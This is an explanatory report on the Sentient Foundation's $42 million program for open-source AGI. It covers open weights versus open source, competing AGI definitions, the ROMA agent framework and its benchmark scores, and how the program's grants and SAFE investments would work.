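# The Sentient Foundation's $42 million program for open-source AGI

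## What the Sentient Foundation announced in June 2026

On 23 June 2026 the Sentient Foundation, a Singapore nonprofit, committed $42 million to people who build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the open. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers have never agreed on a definition. Applications to the Open Source AGI Grant and Investment Program opened with the announcement, and the foundation reviews them as they arrive, with no common deadline.

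The foundation was then four months old. In its launch release of 19 February, the Sentient Foundation (2026) said its purpose was to keep AGI open source and aligned with humanity, and listed grants to developers among its tasks. It works alongside a company, Sentient Labs, and a crypto token, SENT.

The most detailed account of the program is a Chinese report, *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展* (2026), whose title translates roughly as "Sentient Foundation commits $42 million to advance open-source AGI". The portal China.com reposted it on 29 June among its commercial news, with a notice that readers should not trade on it. Two reports in English, The Next Web's *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* (2026) and Open Source For You's *Sentient Launches $42M Fund To Power Open Source AGI*, give the same sum, kinds of funding and supporters. This agreement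 is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all three reports carry the same quotation from an official and much the same wording, so they very probably draw on one press release.

The program has two tracks, grants and investments. The foundation gives grants to researchers, independent developers, public-interest projects and maintainers (the people who keep shared software working), and takes no ownership in return. It invests in startups and teams trying to build a business on open-source AI, on terms it calls standard and founder-friendly. Applicants on either track may keep much of their technology private, as long as at least one critical component is openly available.

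The $42 million figure is a joking reference to Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer works for millions of years on the ultimate question of "life, the universe and everything" and answers 42. The foundation paired the number with its own question about who will get to build AGI, use it and benefit from it. It gave no other reason for the figure, such as an estimate of what open-source developers need.

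At launch the foundation listed four supporters: the Chinese cloud-computing company Alibaba Cloud, the American asset manager Franklin Templeton, Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Science. It expected to name more within months. It did not say whether each was contributing money, computing time, advice or only its name. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI platform Sentient raises $85M co-led by Peter Thiel’s Founder’s Fund* (2024) identified Pramod Viswanath of Princeton and Himanshu Tyagi of the Indian Institute of Science as core contributors to Sentient, and both are among its founders. Because the two universities employ founders of the project, their support is weaker evidence of outside confidence than support from unconnected institutions would be.

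### Models, weights and agents

The model is what companies most often keep closed. It is a very large mathematical function. It turns an input, such as a question in English, into numbers, combines those with billions of stored numbers by multiplying and adding, and produces an output, such as the next word of an answer. The stored numbers are called weights.

Developers set a model's weights through training rather than by hand. They start with random values and have the model predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They measure the error in each prediction and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming. Further training, on examples of good answers and on scored attempts at tasks, teaches the model to follow instructions.

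All that spending produces a set of files. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone with the files and powerful enough hardware can run the model, or change its behavior by training it further on new examples, which developers call fine-tuning. The files can be copied for almost no money and without leaving a trace. As Sentient (2026) pointed out in an October release, a model can cost millions of dollars to train, yet its maker may struggle to prove where it came from once others have copied, altered and repackaged it.

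The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send requests over the internet, usually through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another), and receive only the answers. The maker can charge for each use, turn customers away, block dangerous requests, and change or withdraw the model at any time. SiliconANGLE, explaining Sentient's objections to closed models, noted that outsiders cannot examine or distribute them.

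Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its maker loses most of those powers on the day of release. A hospital can run the model on patient records without sending them to anyone, and a researcher can study its internal workings. Users can keep an old version indefinitely if they dislike the next one, and they can try to train away safeguards they don't want. Much of the hope and fear about open AI comes from the maker's inability to take back the files.

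People who have a model's files may still be unable to run it. A model with 70 billion weights needs more memory than an ordinary home computer has, unless the user compresses it, which reduces its quality somewhat. The largest models need racks of specialised chips. Many people who use open-weight models therefore rent them from a hosting company, much as they would rent a closed one. But several hosts can offer the same open-weight model, so a customer can switch hosts and keep using it. People also disagree about whether downloadable weights are enough to make a model "open source", since the maker may still keep the training data and code private.

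An agent is a system, built on top of a model, that carries out a task in several steps. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest supplier of a machine part and a draft order. The model proposes a step, such as a web search. The surrounding program runs the search and returns the results, and the model proposes the next step. This repeats until the order is ready or the program reaches a limit. Because the program and the model are separate, a developer can publish all of an agent's code even if every step depends on a closed model that somebody else controls.

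Much of Sentient's own output is software built around models. The research that the Sentient Foundation (2026) listed in November includes ROMA, a framework that splits a task among agents and combines their results, along with a search tool and a technique for marking models so that their owners can recognise them. The outside projects that the foundation cited in June as proof that openness can succeed are similarly mixed. Ollama and llama.cpp run downloaded models on a user's own machine, and LeRobot is a robotics toolkit. Only DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is known mainly for training large models. Despite the "AGI" in its title, the program is not only for people who train giant models.

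### The foundation's case for a dedicated fund

The foundation says billions of dollars flow into closed platforms, while open-source AI has long lacked a dedicated source of funding to support developers, researchers and startups at scale. They therefore compete against companies with far larger budgets, and if they lose, it argues, a few providers will control access to the most capable AI.

Sachi Kamiya, the foundation's director of venture and growth, said that "A few companies are trying to become the OPEC of intelligence", referring to the group of oil-exporting states that coordinate production to influence the price. The comparison is accurate in that a company serving a closed model meters it, sets the price and decides who may have it, all of which Kamiya went on to complain about. But OPEC's members agree with one another to restrict supply, and she offered no evidence that AI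 companies, which compete for customers, do anything similar. Her complaint still applies to dependence on a small number of suppliers. Competition eases that problem without removing it, because a customer who changes supplier still doesn't have the model's weights.

In the Chinese text, Kamiya also predicts that open models, which she says are improving at remarkable speed, will eventually catch up with the best closed ones. She gives no date. When that happens, she says, the people who build on them should share in the gains and not pay rent for intelligence forever. Her forecast is a little at odds with her complaint about funding, because if open models are bound to catch up anyway, a shortage of money can't determine whether they do. The two are consistent if the fund exists mainly to settle who profits afterwards, as her remark about rent suggests.

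The foundation also appeals to precedent. The internet runs on open protocols, and much of cloud computing runs on open-source software. The Next Web gives the examples of Linux, an operating system, and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. These cases show that the whole world can come to depend on software that no single company owns. They are a less certain guide to AI models, because a volunteer can improve Linux on a laptop in their spare time, whereas somebody has to pay for the computing behind a large model before volunteers have anything to improve. This difference strengthens the case for a fund, but it also means that a useful fund would have to be larger.

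Some dedicated funding for open-source AI existed well before June 2026. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced the third batch of open-source AI grants from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That program funds researchers, hackers and small teams outside the major laboratories and takes no stake in their work. In February 2026 the data company Snorkel AI started a $3 million program for open datasets and tests of AI agents, according to Open Source For You's *Snorkel AI Unveils First US$3M Open Benchmarks Grant Cohort* (2026). Neither program is a serious objection to the foundation's claim that dedicated funding is missing, because that claim was about scale. Snorkel's program is a fourteenth of the size of Sentient's, and the Andreessen Horowitz batch concentrated on ways of testing models.

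The foundation called its program one of the largest commitments dedicated exclusively to open-source AGI. That may be literally true, but largely because few funders describe their programs as "exclusively" for "AGI". The $42 million is not among the largest sums set aside for open AI of any kind. Current AI, a nonprofit whose backers include France, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce, is building a free, public alternative to the large technology companies' models. It had $400 million committed as of July, nearly ten times what Sentient has promised, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Open-source AI has some dedicated funding, but very little compared with what the closed companies spend.

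### What the foundation did not disclose

The foundation announced a total of $42 million but published very little that would help an outsider assess it. None of the three accounts of the announcement gives the source of the money, the split between grants and investments, the size of any award, or the date by which the foundation will have spent it all. Applicants may have learned more from the foundation directly.

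The source of the money matters because the foundation may not hold all $42 million in cash. It might be counting on later payments from partners or on its holdings of SENT, a crypto token. If the money is in SENT, a fall in the token's price before the foundation pays its awards would shrink the program unless someone made up the difference.

The split between grants and investments matters just as much. The foundation doesn't get a grant back, but an investment buys a stake that may later return the money with a profit. The announcement fits either a program that invests $38 million of the total in startups or one that gives out the same amount in grants. The first would be a small venture fund that also makes some grants, and the second would be one of the more generous funders of open-source AI developers.

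Award sizes would show whom the program can help. At an average of $50,000, the money would cover 840 awards, each enough to keep a maintainer at work for some months. At an average of $2 million, it would cover 21 awards, each closer to what a young company needs. Spending would average $21 million a year if the program ran for two years and $4.2 million a year if it ran for ten. With no end date, outsiders can't tell whether the program is on schedule.

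In June, the foundation said it was forming an advisory council of experienced people from the open-source AI community to help set priorities. It did not name any members or say whether the council or the foundation's own staff would make the final decisions on applications.

The OpenAI Foundation disclosed more about a grant program it announced the same month. Its *Committing to communities* (2026) offered $50 million to American nonprofits that want to use AI in their work, with applications closing on 15 July. On 1 October, its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced the 163 organisations that would share the money, an average of about $307,000 each. The two programs have different aims, and rolling review does not produce a single list of winners as one round of applications does. Still, a funder that uses rolling review can publish a range of award sizes, or a budget for each year,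 on the day it opens.

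## What "open-source AGI" means and how much must be open

Researchers disagree about which systems, if any, count as AGI, and developers disagree about how much a company must publish before it can call an AI system open source. The foundation has taken a position on openness because it needs a rule for who may apply. According to *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展*, it will judge applications on technical capability, effect on the wider ecosystem, degree of openness and long-term potential. It doesn't need a definition of AGI to do this, since an applicant could do well on all four criteria with software that nobody would call generally intelligent.

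### Competing definitions of AGI

Proposed definitions of AGI differ mainly in what they measure. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) collects many alternatives. The nonprofit ARC Prize measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, using unfamiliar environments whose goals the system has to work out for itself. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework separates the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them, so a system can be partway to AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

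One system can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, a company might train software to do most office jobs well by giving it millions of examples of each. That software might satisfy OpenAI's definition, but it wouldn't meet ARC Prize's if it needed another million examples to learn a new job.

The disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era" and later said, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*). Huang was praising a customer's product, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's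 *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

The AGI Society pointed out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. The Society compared Astra's results with the proposed tests and found strong but incomplete evidence of AGI. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's current test, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI reported Astra scores ranging from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, to 41.4% on AutomationBench.

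In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) read Brockman's slogan as a historical claim that people may one day date AGI from about this time. He judged Astra to be "proto-AGI" because nobody had shown that it could match people across the full range of real life, in open-ended invention or in most economically valuable work. That seems fair given such uneven scores, though anyone who defines AGI by mathematical reasoning alone could reasonably say that it has arrived.

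### AGI as a network of agents

Brockman and Huang were both talking about a single model, but Sentient expects AGI to come from many systems working together. The Sentient Foundation's *Advancing open-source AGI* describes GRID, the network that Sentient Labs is building, as more than 100 models, agents, tools and research projects that work as one system. In its description on the crypto-market site DEX Screener, Sentient calls GRID "the first real step toward open-source AGI" and adds datasets and computing power to the list of parts. Sentient plans to use SENT to reward the outside builders who contribute these parts.

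The network could send a question about medicine and tax law to a specialist agent in each field, then combine their answers. It would also improve whenever someone added a better part, without anyone training a giant model. But coordination can't supply an ability that every part lacks. The network is also likely to be strongest on tasks for which somebody has already built a specialist, which is nearly the opposite of what ARC Prize is looking for.

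Sentient's view also changes what people should test, since it means assessing the collection of systems as a whole. Around the time of the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof had not yet been independently checked. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society declined to credit Astra with work that several systems had shared. Under Sentient's view, such joint work would count.

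The most important consequence for the program is that openness becomes harder to define. A single model's maker either publishes the weights or doesn't, but a network has hundreds of parts with different owners, and some may be open while others are closed. Anyone who calls such a network "open source" needs a rule for how much of it must be open.

### What a developer can publish

The Open Source Initiative is the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its board approved a separate definition for AI in October 2024, after consulting more than 100 participants from 27 countries. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use an AI system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, without asking permission. So that people can exercise those freedoms, the developer must also provide the system in the form they would prefer for modifying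 it.

For ordinary software that form is the source code, which programmers write and can edit. An AI model has no exact equivalent, because its behavior comes from weights that nobody wrote by hand. The definition therefore covers several things that a developer could publish or withhold:

| What the developer publishes | What others can do with it | Typical open-weight release | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 |
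|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model and fine-tune it | Yes | Required |
| Inference code, which runs the model | Run it without writing their own software | Usually | Required |
| Training code, including the code that filters data | Repeat the training or change it | No | Required |
| Training data | See what the model learned from, and retrain without some of it | No | Detailed information required |
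| Licence | Use all of this legally | Varies, and some licences restrict use | Must permit any use, study, change and sharing |

The training data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* is a compromise. A developer must describe all the data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that others can get, free or for a fee. The information has to be good enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The commentary goes a little further than the definition itself and says developers must share all the training data they legally can.

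The exception exists because some developers can't lawfully publish their data. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of patients who agree to a developer training a medical model on their records but not to the records being published. Similarly, European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but not redistribute copies.

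Critics have attacked this compromise from both sides. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that training data is a neural network's source code, because developers use it to program the network. He wrote that a definition that lets them withhold some of it "makes no sense", and he suspected that industry had co-opted the Open Source Initiative. A commenter in *open weights open source*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that weights under an open-source licence, with code for fine-tuning, are enough, because people who want to change a model start from its weights. Training a similar model from scratch is far more expensive and, in the commenter's view, isn't really modification. Another participant replied that spending a fortune to turn source code into a finished file doesn't make a program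 open source.

Each side is right about a different freedom. The weights are usually the best starting point for modifying a model, but they leave out a great deal that is needed to study one. *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, by Gary Marcus, gives persuasive examples. Users of an open-weight model can't remove all the Reddit posts from its training to see whether it becomes safer. They also can't check whether the answers to a test were in the training data, so they may mistake memorization for reasoning. Marcus contrasts such models with OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Nvidia's Nemotron, whose makers also publish the data and training recipes. These models show that full openness is possible, although both makers have sources of income other than selling access to them.

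The Open Source Initiative has not revised its definition, and its website still listed version 1.0 when it published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December. In October it held small private discussions in Raleigh and Barcelona. Its page *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invited people to use them to give their views on the definition's future. Data is likely to remain the hardest part. RedMonk's *oss summit 2026* (2026), a report from a large open-source conference in May, describes data as one of the last obstacles to open AI and reports no consensus on how to license it.

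### The one-component rule

The foundation requires much less. An applicant must keep at least one critical component open and show that it contributes materially to the project's value and adoption. Degree of openness is also one of the four selection criteria, so a project that barely meets the minimum may lose to a more open one.

The rule is looser in the English accounts than in the Chinese one. In The Next Web's version, the open component must contribute to "adoption, innovation, or ecosystem growth", so any one of these would apparently be enough. The Chinese text joins value and adoption with "and". Neither version defines "critical", and "openly available" doesn't necessarily mean released under an open-source licence. A company that let anyone download its model's weights but banned commercial use could argue that it qualified.

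The Open Source Initiative also assesses parts separately. Its definition applies the same requirements to a whole system, a model or a set of weights, so a company may call one program open source if it meets them, but may not extend the label to the closed product around it. Weights don't qualify by themselves, because "open source weights" must come with the training code and the information about data. In 2025 the organisation's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, rejected the popular idea that openness is a spectrum and described open source as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't. Sentient's rule also sets a threshold, but a project can meet it with a single open part.

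The "open core" business model is a closer comparison. An open-core company publishes a working product under an open-source licence and sells closed additions, such as security controls for large firms. GitLab, whose software helps teams manage their code, works this way, and customers who stop paying still have a useful product. Sentient's rule permits open core but doesn't require the open part to work without the closed part, so a company could keep the core closed and open something around it.

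Another funder, Humanity AI (2026), opened a $10 million call for community projects in September. It gives priority to proposals that use open-weight or open-source models, but does not require them. Sentient's applicants, by contrast, may leave the model itself closed.

The foundation says that llama.cpp, Ollama, LeRobot and DeepSeek have already shown that its approach works. All four pass its test comfortably:

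- **llama.cpp** is open-source software in the traditional sense, because its developers publish all the code under a permissive licence. It contains no model of its own, so the openness of whatever it runs depends on somebody else.
- **Ollama** also has an open main program, but the company behind it sells hosted use of larger models, which makes it the nearest of the four to open core.
- **LeRobot**, from the AI company Hugging Face, offers open code for controlling robots, together with trained models and datasets of robot movements. It comes closest to the Open Source Initiative's ideal because so much of the data is public.
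- **DeepSeek** publishes the weights of its large models under a permissive licence but keeps the training data private. The Open Source Initiative welcomed its release of more training code for its R1 model. DeepSeek's models still fall short of the definition without detailed information about the data.

These examples support the rule less than they appear to. Three of the projects publish nearly all their main software, and DeepSeek publishes the most expensive thing it makes. The examples show that very open projects can win users around the world, but not that a mostly closed project with one open part, the kind only a loose rule would admit, does much for open AI. Popularity also isn't the same as income, so a startup can learn little from llama.cpp's success about how to pay its staff.

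A hypothetical startup called Harbor keeps its model's weights on its own servers but publishes the interface other programs use to send it requests. The interface is critical in one sense, because customers can't reach the model without it, and a good one helps adoption. Harbor might qualify under the rule's "or" wording but probably shouldn't under the "and" wording, since nearly all the value is in the closed model.

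Harbor has a real counterpart. In October 2026 OpenAI donated Open Responses, a standard template for such interfaces that it had modelled on its own, to a consortium that maintains open AI tools (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). The template lets developers move their software with little rewriting to any provider that adopts it. But it gives them no part of OpenAI's models, and it also makes moving to OpenAI easier.

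Suppose another startup, Lantern, publishes a complete framework for research agents, but each step of the agent's work calls a closed model from another company. Lantern has a much better claim to openness than Harbor because it has opened everything it made, and the framework may account for much of the agent's performance. But its users still depend on a company that could raise prices or withdraw the model. How much that matters depends on what the framework contributes and whether users can replace the model. Sentient's own ROMA offers some evidence on both.

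### ROMA as a worked example

ROMA is an open framework for agents that work on long tasks. *ROMA*, a February 2026 paper by researchers at Sentient and four American universities, starts from the common problem that agents get worse during a long task if they keep every search result and note in the model's input. This happens because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its performance tends to fall as that text gets longer.

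ROMA breaks up the job and gives each piece only the information it needs. Four components do this, each of them a language model with its own instructions:

1. The Atomizer decides whether a task is simple enough to do directly.
2. If it isn't, the Planner divides it into subtasks and records which of them depend on others.
3. Executors carry out the simple tasks by searching, reasoning, writing or running code.
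4. The Aggregator checks the results, combines them and passes a short version upwards.

Every subtask goes through the same procedure, so a subtask can split again. For a task *t*, the whole method is:

*solve(t) = execute(t)* if *t* is simple enough; otherwise *solve(t) = aggregate(solve(s) for every subtask s in plan(t))*

If a user asks whether solar panels or batteries fell further in price over the past decade, the Atomizer classifies the question as too complex for one step. The Planner creates two searches that can run at the same time, one for solar prices and one for battery prices, and a comparison that must wait for both. If the battery search proves too broad, because cars and power grids use different kinds, ROMA divides it again. The Aggregator then discards most of what the Executors read and returns the figures that answer the question. ROMA records every step, so a user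 who doubts the answer can find where it went wrong.

The procedure can fail at each stage. The Planner may miss a necessary subtask or create redundant ones, and the Aggregator may discard the crucial piece of evidence. The procedure also uses a lot of text. When ROMA wrote stories, each chapter took on average about 74,000 tokens of input (tokens are the units of text that models process) to produce about 3,000 tokens of output. This cost only about five cents per chapter because the underlying model was cheap.

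The researchers tested ROMA on five benchmarks. They used GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, for questions that needed searching, and open-weight versions of DeepSeek for writing and for designing experiments.

| Benchmark | Underlying model | That model without ROMA | Best rival in the comparison | ROMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0: 111 questions on which web sources conflict | GLM-4.6 | 14.5% | Kimi-Researcher, 36.0% | 45.9% |
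| FRAMES: 824 questions that each need several Wikipedia pages | GLM-4.6 | 71.2% | Kimi-Researcher, 78.8% | 82.3% |
| SimpleQA: 4,326 short factual questions | GLM-4.6 | 91.9% | Liner Pro Reasoning, 95.3% | 93.9% |
| EQ-Bench: long stories, scored out of 100 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.8 | 79.8 |
| AbGen: designs for experiments, scored out of 5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4.79 | DeepSeek-Reasoner, 4.90 | 4.93 |

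The SEAL-0 result is the most impressive. GLM-4.6 could already search the web without ROMA, yet ROMA roughly tripled its score. The paper attributes the gain to the architecture, which is fair if GLM-4.6 had an equally good search tool in both cases. The lead over Kimi-Researcher, an agent that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained specially for research, is less certain. The gap of 9.9 percentage points amounts to eleven of 111 questions, and chance could account for a good part of it. On SimpleQA, where most questions need only one good search, ROMA added only two points.

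The EQ-Bench result needs more caution. With its original instructions, ROMA scored 71.9, no better than DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. It reached 79.8 after the researchers used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions, and that figure is the best of five runs. A Claude model marked the stories, which the researchers acknowledge may have favored other Claude models. Better instructions closed the gap with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this test, and dividing up the work doesn't seem to have helped by itself. The closed systems in all these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

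ROMA's forerunner was Open Deep Search, a simpler search agent that Salaheddin Alzubi and colleagues published in 2025. It combined web search with an open-weight reasoning model. With DeepSeek-R1 it scored 75.3% on FRAMES, against 30.1% for the same model without search, so most of its advantage came from search. It scored only 9.9% on SEAL-0, where deciding which pages to believe is harder than finding them. ROMA's extra components mainly improved the SEAL-0 score.

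ROMA's code is public, and the paper lists its results under "open-source", but those results relied on a mix of open-weight and closed models. GLM-4.6 has open weights but is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. On the three benchmarks that required search, ROMA got its evidence through GPT-5-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google proposed the improved instructions for EQ-Bench, though these are ordinary text that anyone can now copy. The paper also lists Kimi-Researcher under "open-source" while marking it as not publicly available at the time of the tests.

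When the framework is public but the model is closed, users can read how ROMA divides a task, change its instructions, trace an error to the step that caused it and share an improved version. They can't do any of this with the model's reasoning, and they depend on the model's owner as much as any other customer of a closed model does.

ROMA works with many models, and users can assign a different one to each component, so they aren't tied to a single model. This puts them in a much better position than Harbor's customers. However, a benchmark score applies only to the combination of framework, model and search tool that was tested. Someone who replaced GPT-5-mini with an open search tool would have to run SEAL-0 again to learn whether ROMA still scored 45.9%.

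The scores also bear on whether a framework "contributes materially" to a project's value. The framework plainly did so on SEAL-0 but made little difference on SimpleQA. Lantern might therefore deserve a grant for a tool that weighs conflicting evidence, but not for one that uses the same framework to look up simple facts.

### How loose the rule should be

The best argument for a loose rule is that startups need income. If a company publishes everything, larger firms can sell the same product more cheaply because they didn't pay to develop it. If only fully open projects could apply, the investment track would have few businesses to choose from. The Next Web reports that the foundation considers flexibility essential for open-source AI to compete with closed alternatives. A strict rule based on the Open Source Initiative's definition would also exclude DeepSeek, which has done more than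 almost anyone to make capable models available to others. The public also benefits when a company that would otherwise have published nothing releases one useful open component.

The argument against is that people could no longer learn anything from the label. "Open source" is a useful term because users can count on certain freedoms without reading the details. Lawmakers rely on it too, as in the European Union's AI Act, which relaxes some obligations for open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative warned that the term could become a "marketing buzzword" if companies used it without a clear definition. On a literal reading, even the companies Sentient opposes could qualify by offering one open component. OpenAI has Open Responses, and Deutscher reports that Anthropic has donated Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions to agents, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting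 models to tools. These have helped spread closed models, and ROMA itself can use the protocol.

The objection is much stronger against the name than against the funding. A foundation may sensibly support a partly open company, but calling the result "open-source AGI" suggests that anyone could run, study and rebuild the whole system, and the rule doesn't ensure that. The foundation could remove most of the confusion by stating, for each award, which component is open, under what licence, and whether the project still works when someone replaces the closed parts. ROMA would do fairly well on that last test, and Harbor would fail it.

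## How the grants and investments work

An applicant with at least one open-source critical component can ask the Sentient Foundation for a grant or an investment. Unlike a grant, an investment gives the foundation a claim on part of the company. That claim could end up worth nothing or several times what the foundation paid.

### The grant track

The grants are for researchers, open-source maintainers, independent developers and public-interest projects. According to *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展*, the foundation asks for no equity (shares in a company), claims no ownership and places no limits on the project's future development. Grantees keep the rights to their work. Funders call this money non-dilutive because existing owners keep the same percentage of the company.

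These terms suit people who have no company to sell shares in, which may include someone who fixes bugs in a free software library. If that person starts a company later, they can seek investors without having already given up a share in exchange for this funding.

The promise not to limit a project's future is hard to reconcile with the program's openness rule. According to The Next Web, a team must show that one critical element "remains openly available". Suppose a grantee publishes a tool, gains thousands of users and then closes every later version. If the foundation can object, it does limit the project's future, but if it can't, the openness it paid for may not last much longer than the grant. Users could keep the old version if it had an open licence, but somebody would have to maintain it. A sensible compromise would be to require that whatever the grant pays for stays open and let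 the team decide what to do with later work.

The Sentient Foundation has also invited applications for 2026 on its home page, offering "targeted grants and fellowships," mentoring, and chances to speak at its events. It is unclear whether the $42 million includes those awards.

### The investment track

The investments are for startups and teams trying to build businesses on open-source AI. The foundation says it will use standard, founder-friendly terms to help promising teams expand while they keep openness as a core principle. The contract is not public, so the best guide to what "standard" and "founder-friendly" mean here is common practice among early-stage investors.

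Most of them now use a simple agreement for future equity, or SAFE. The American startup investor Y Combinator introduced it in late 2013 and offers the current forms for free at *Download the Safe*. Carta, which manages share records for startups, reports in *In the pre-seed market, valuation caps on new SAFEs keep getting bigger* that SAFEs made up 93% of pre-seed rounds, the earliest stage of outside funding, in the second quarter of 2026. The share was the same in 2025 for pre-seed rounds under $500,000, according to Carta's *A disappearing middle*.

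A SAFE lets an investor fund a startup before the two sides agree on what it is worth, which is very hard to estimate when the company has little more than its founders and some code. Under Y Combinator's *SAFE (Simple Agreement for Future Equity)*, the investor pays now and the company issues "the right to certain shares" in return. The investor usually gets those shares in the startup's next priced round, when it sells stock at an agreed price.

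The terms are easy on founders. A SAFE isn't a debt and has no interest or repayment date, as Terms.Law's *SAFE Agreement Generator* explains. The older alternative, a convertible note, is a loan that can turn into shares, and it can come due while the startup is short of cash. The standard SAFE also gives its holder no vote or board seat.

The main number in most SAFEs is the valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money converts into shares. A lower cap gives the investor more of the company. Y Combinator also offers American startups two versions without a cap. One gives the investor a discount on the price the next investors pay. The other has no discount but lets the investor adopt better terms if the startup later offers them to someone else. For startups formed in Singapore, Canada or the Cayman Islands, Y Combinator offers only the version with a cap.

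A SAFE can therefore be "standard" without being "founder-friendly." In Y Combinator's contract, both parties declare that they have changed only the blanks and bracketed terms, but the cap is one of the blanks. A $250,000 SAFE with a $2 million cap would be standard, and the founders would give up an eighth of their company. An applicant should ask the foundation about the cap first, and then whether it wants rights to any crypto token the startup may issue, as investors in crypto companies often do.

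### One team, two kinds of money

Lantern, the invented startup that publishes a framework for research agents, illustrates the difference between the tracks. The figures in this example are also invented. Lantern's founders own the whole company and need $250,000.

If the money comes as a grant, Lantern's owners keep 100% of the company. The foundation can expect no money back, however well Lantern does. Its only return is the public benefit of whatever Lantern builds and shares.

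Now suppose that the same $250,000 comes as a SAFE with a post-money valuation cap of $5 million. "Post-money" means that the $5 million includes the money from this SAFE and any others. As IPO Hub explains, the investor's share is the investment divided by the cap:

*$250,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 5%*

The founders have in effect sold 5% of the company and kept 95%. If they sell a second SAFE for $500,000 with the same cap, its buyer gets 10% and the founders drop to 85%, but the foundation still has 5%. Later post-money SAFEs dilute the founders and not the earlier SAFE investors, so a team that signs several small ones can give up more of the company than it realizes.

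A priced round dilutes all existing owners. Suppose Lantern sells no second SAFE, and investors later put in $5 million at a pre-money valuation of $20 million. The company is then worth $25 million, and the new investors own 20% of it. The foundation's share falls from 5% to 4%, which is worth $1 million on paper. The founders own 76%, compared with the 80% they would have owned if the foundation had made a grant instead.

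The founders could also lose more than 5%. If new investors valued Lantern at only $3 million, the SAFE would convert at their lower price, and the foundation would get about 8.3% before the new investors' shares diluted its stake. Y Combinator's *Quick Start Guide* warns that this can happen even when the valuation is close to the cap. One reason is that new investors often make a startup set aside extra shares for employees first, which lowers the price of each share.

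What each side eventually receives depends on how the company ends:

| Invented outcome for Lantern | Foundation, after a grant | Foundation, after the SAFE | Founders, after a grant | Founders, after the SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes with no money left | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sells for $2 million before any priced round | $0 | $250,000 | $2 million | $1.75 million |
| Raises the $5 million, then sells for $50 million | $0 | $2 million | $40 million | $38 million |

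In the small sale, the foundation's 5% share of $2 million is worth only $100,000, but the foundation gets its $250,000 back because the standard SAFE lets the holder take the larger of its original payment and the value of its share. The large sale returns eight times the investment.

Many open-source businesses never sell the company or raise more money. If Lantern earned enough from consulting to pay its staff for twenty years, the SAFE would never convert. The foundation would get nothing unless Lantern paid dividends, so its investment would end up much like a grant. A funder that needs returns will tend to avoid such companies, however useful their software is. The program can support them if the foundation is willing to use the grant track for small businesses as well as for volunteers.

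The $5 million cap is on the low side. Carta's *State of Pre-Seed* puts the median cap in 2025 at around $10 million for American rounds of $250,000 to $1 million, and caps have risen since. At $10 million, the same investment would buy 2.5% of Lantern. Founders of a typical American startup probably wouldn't find a $5 million cap friendly, though a team somewhere with fewer investors might.

### How a nonprofit can invest

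A nonprofit can make a profit, but it can't pay it out to owners as a company can. Many charities and universities hold shares and spend the income on their work.

A foundation can also invest because the investment serves its mission. Under American tax law, this is called a program-related investment. Its main purpose must be charitable, and making money can't be a significant purpose, though the investment may make a profit. Sentient's investment track looks much like this, since its stated aim is to strengthen open-source AI. The American rules are a reasonable standard for comparison, though they don't bind a Singapore foundation.

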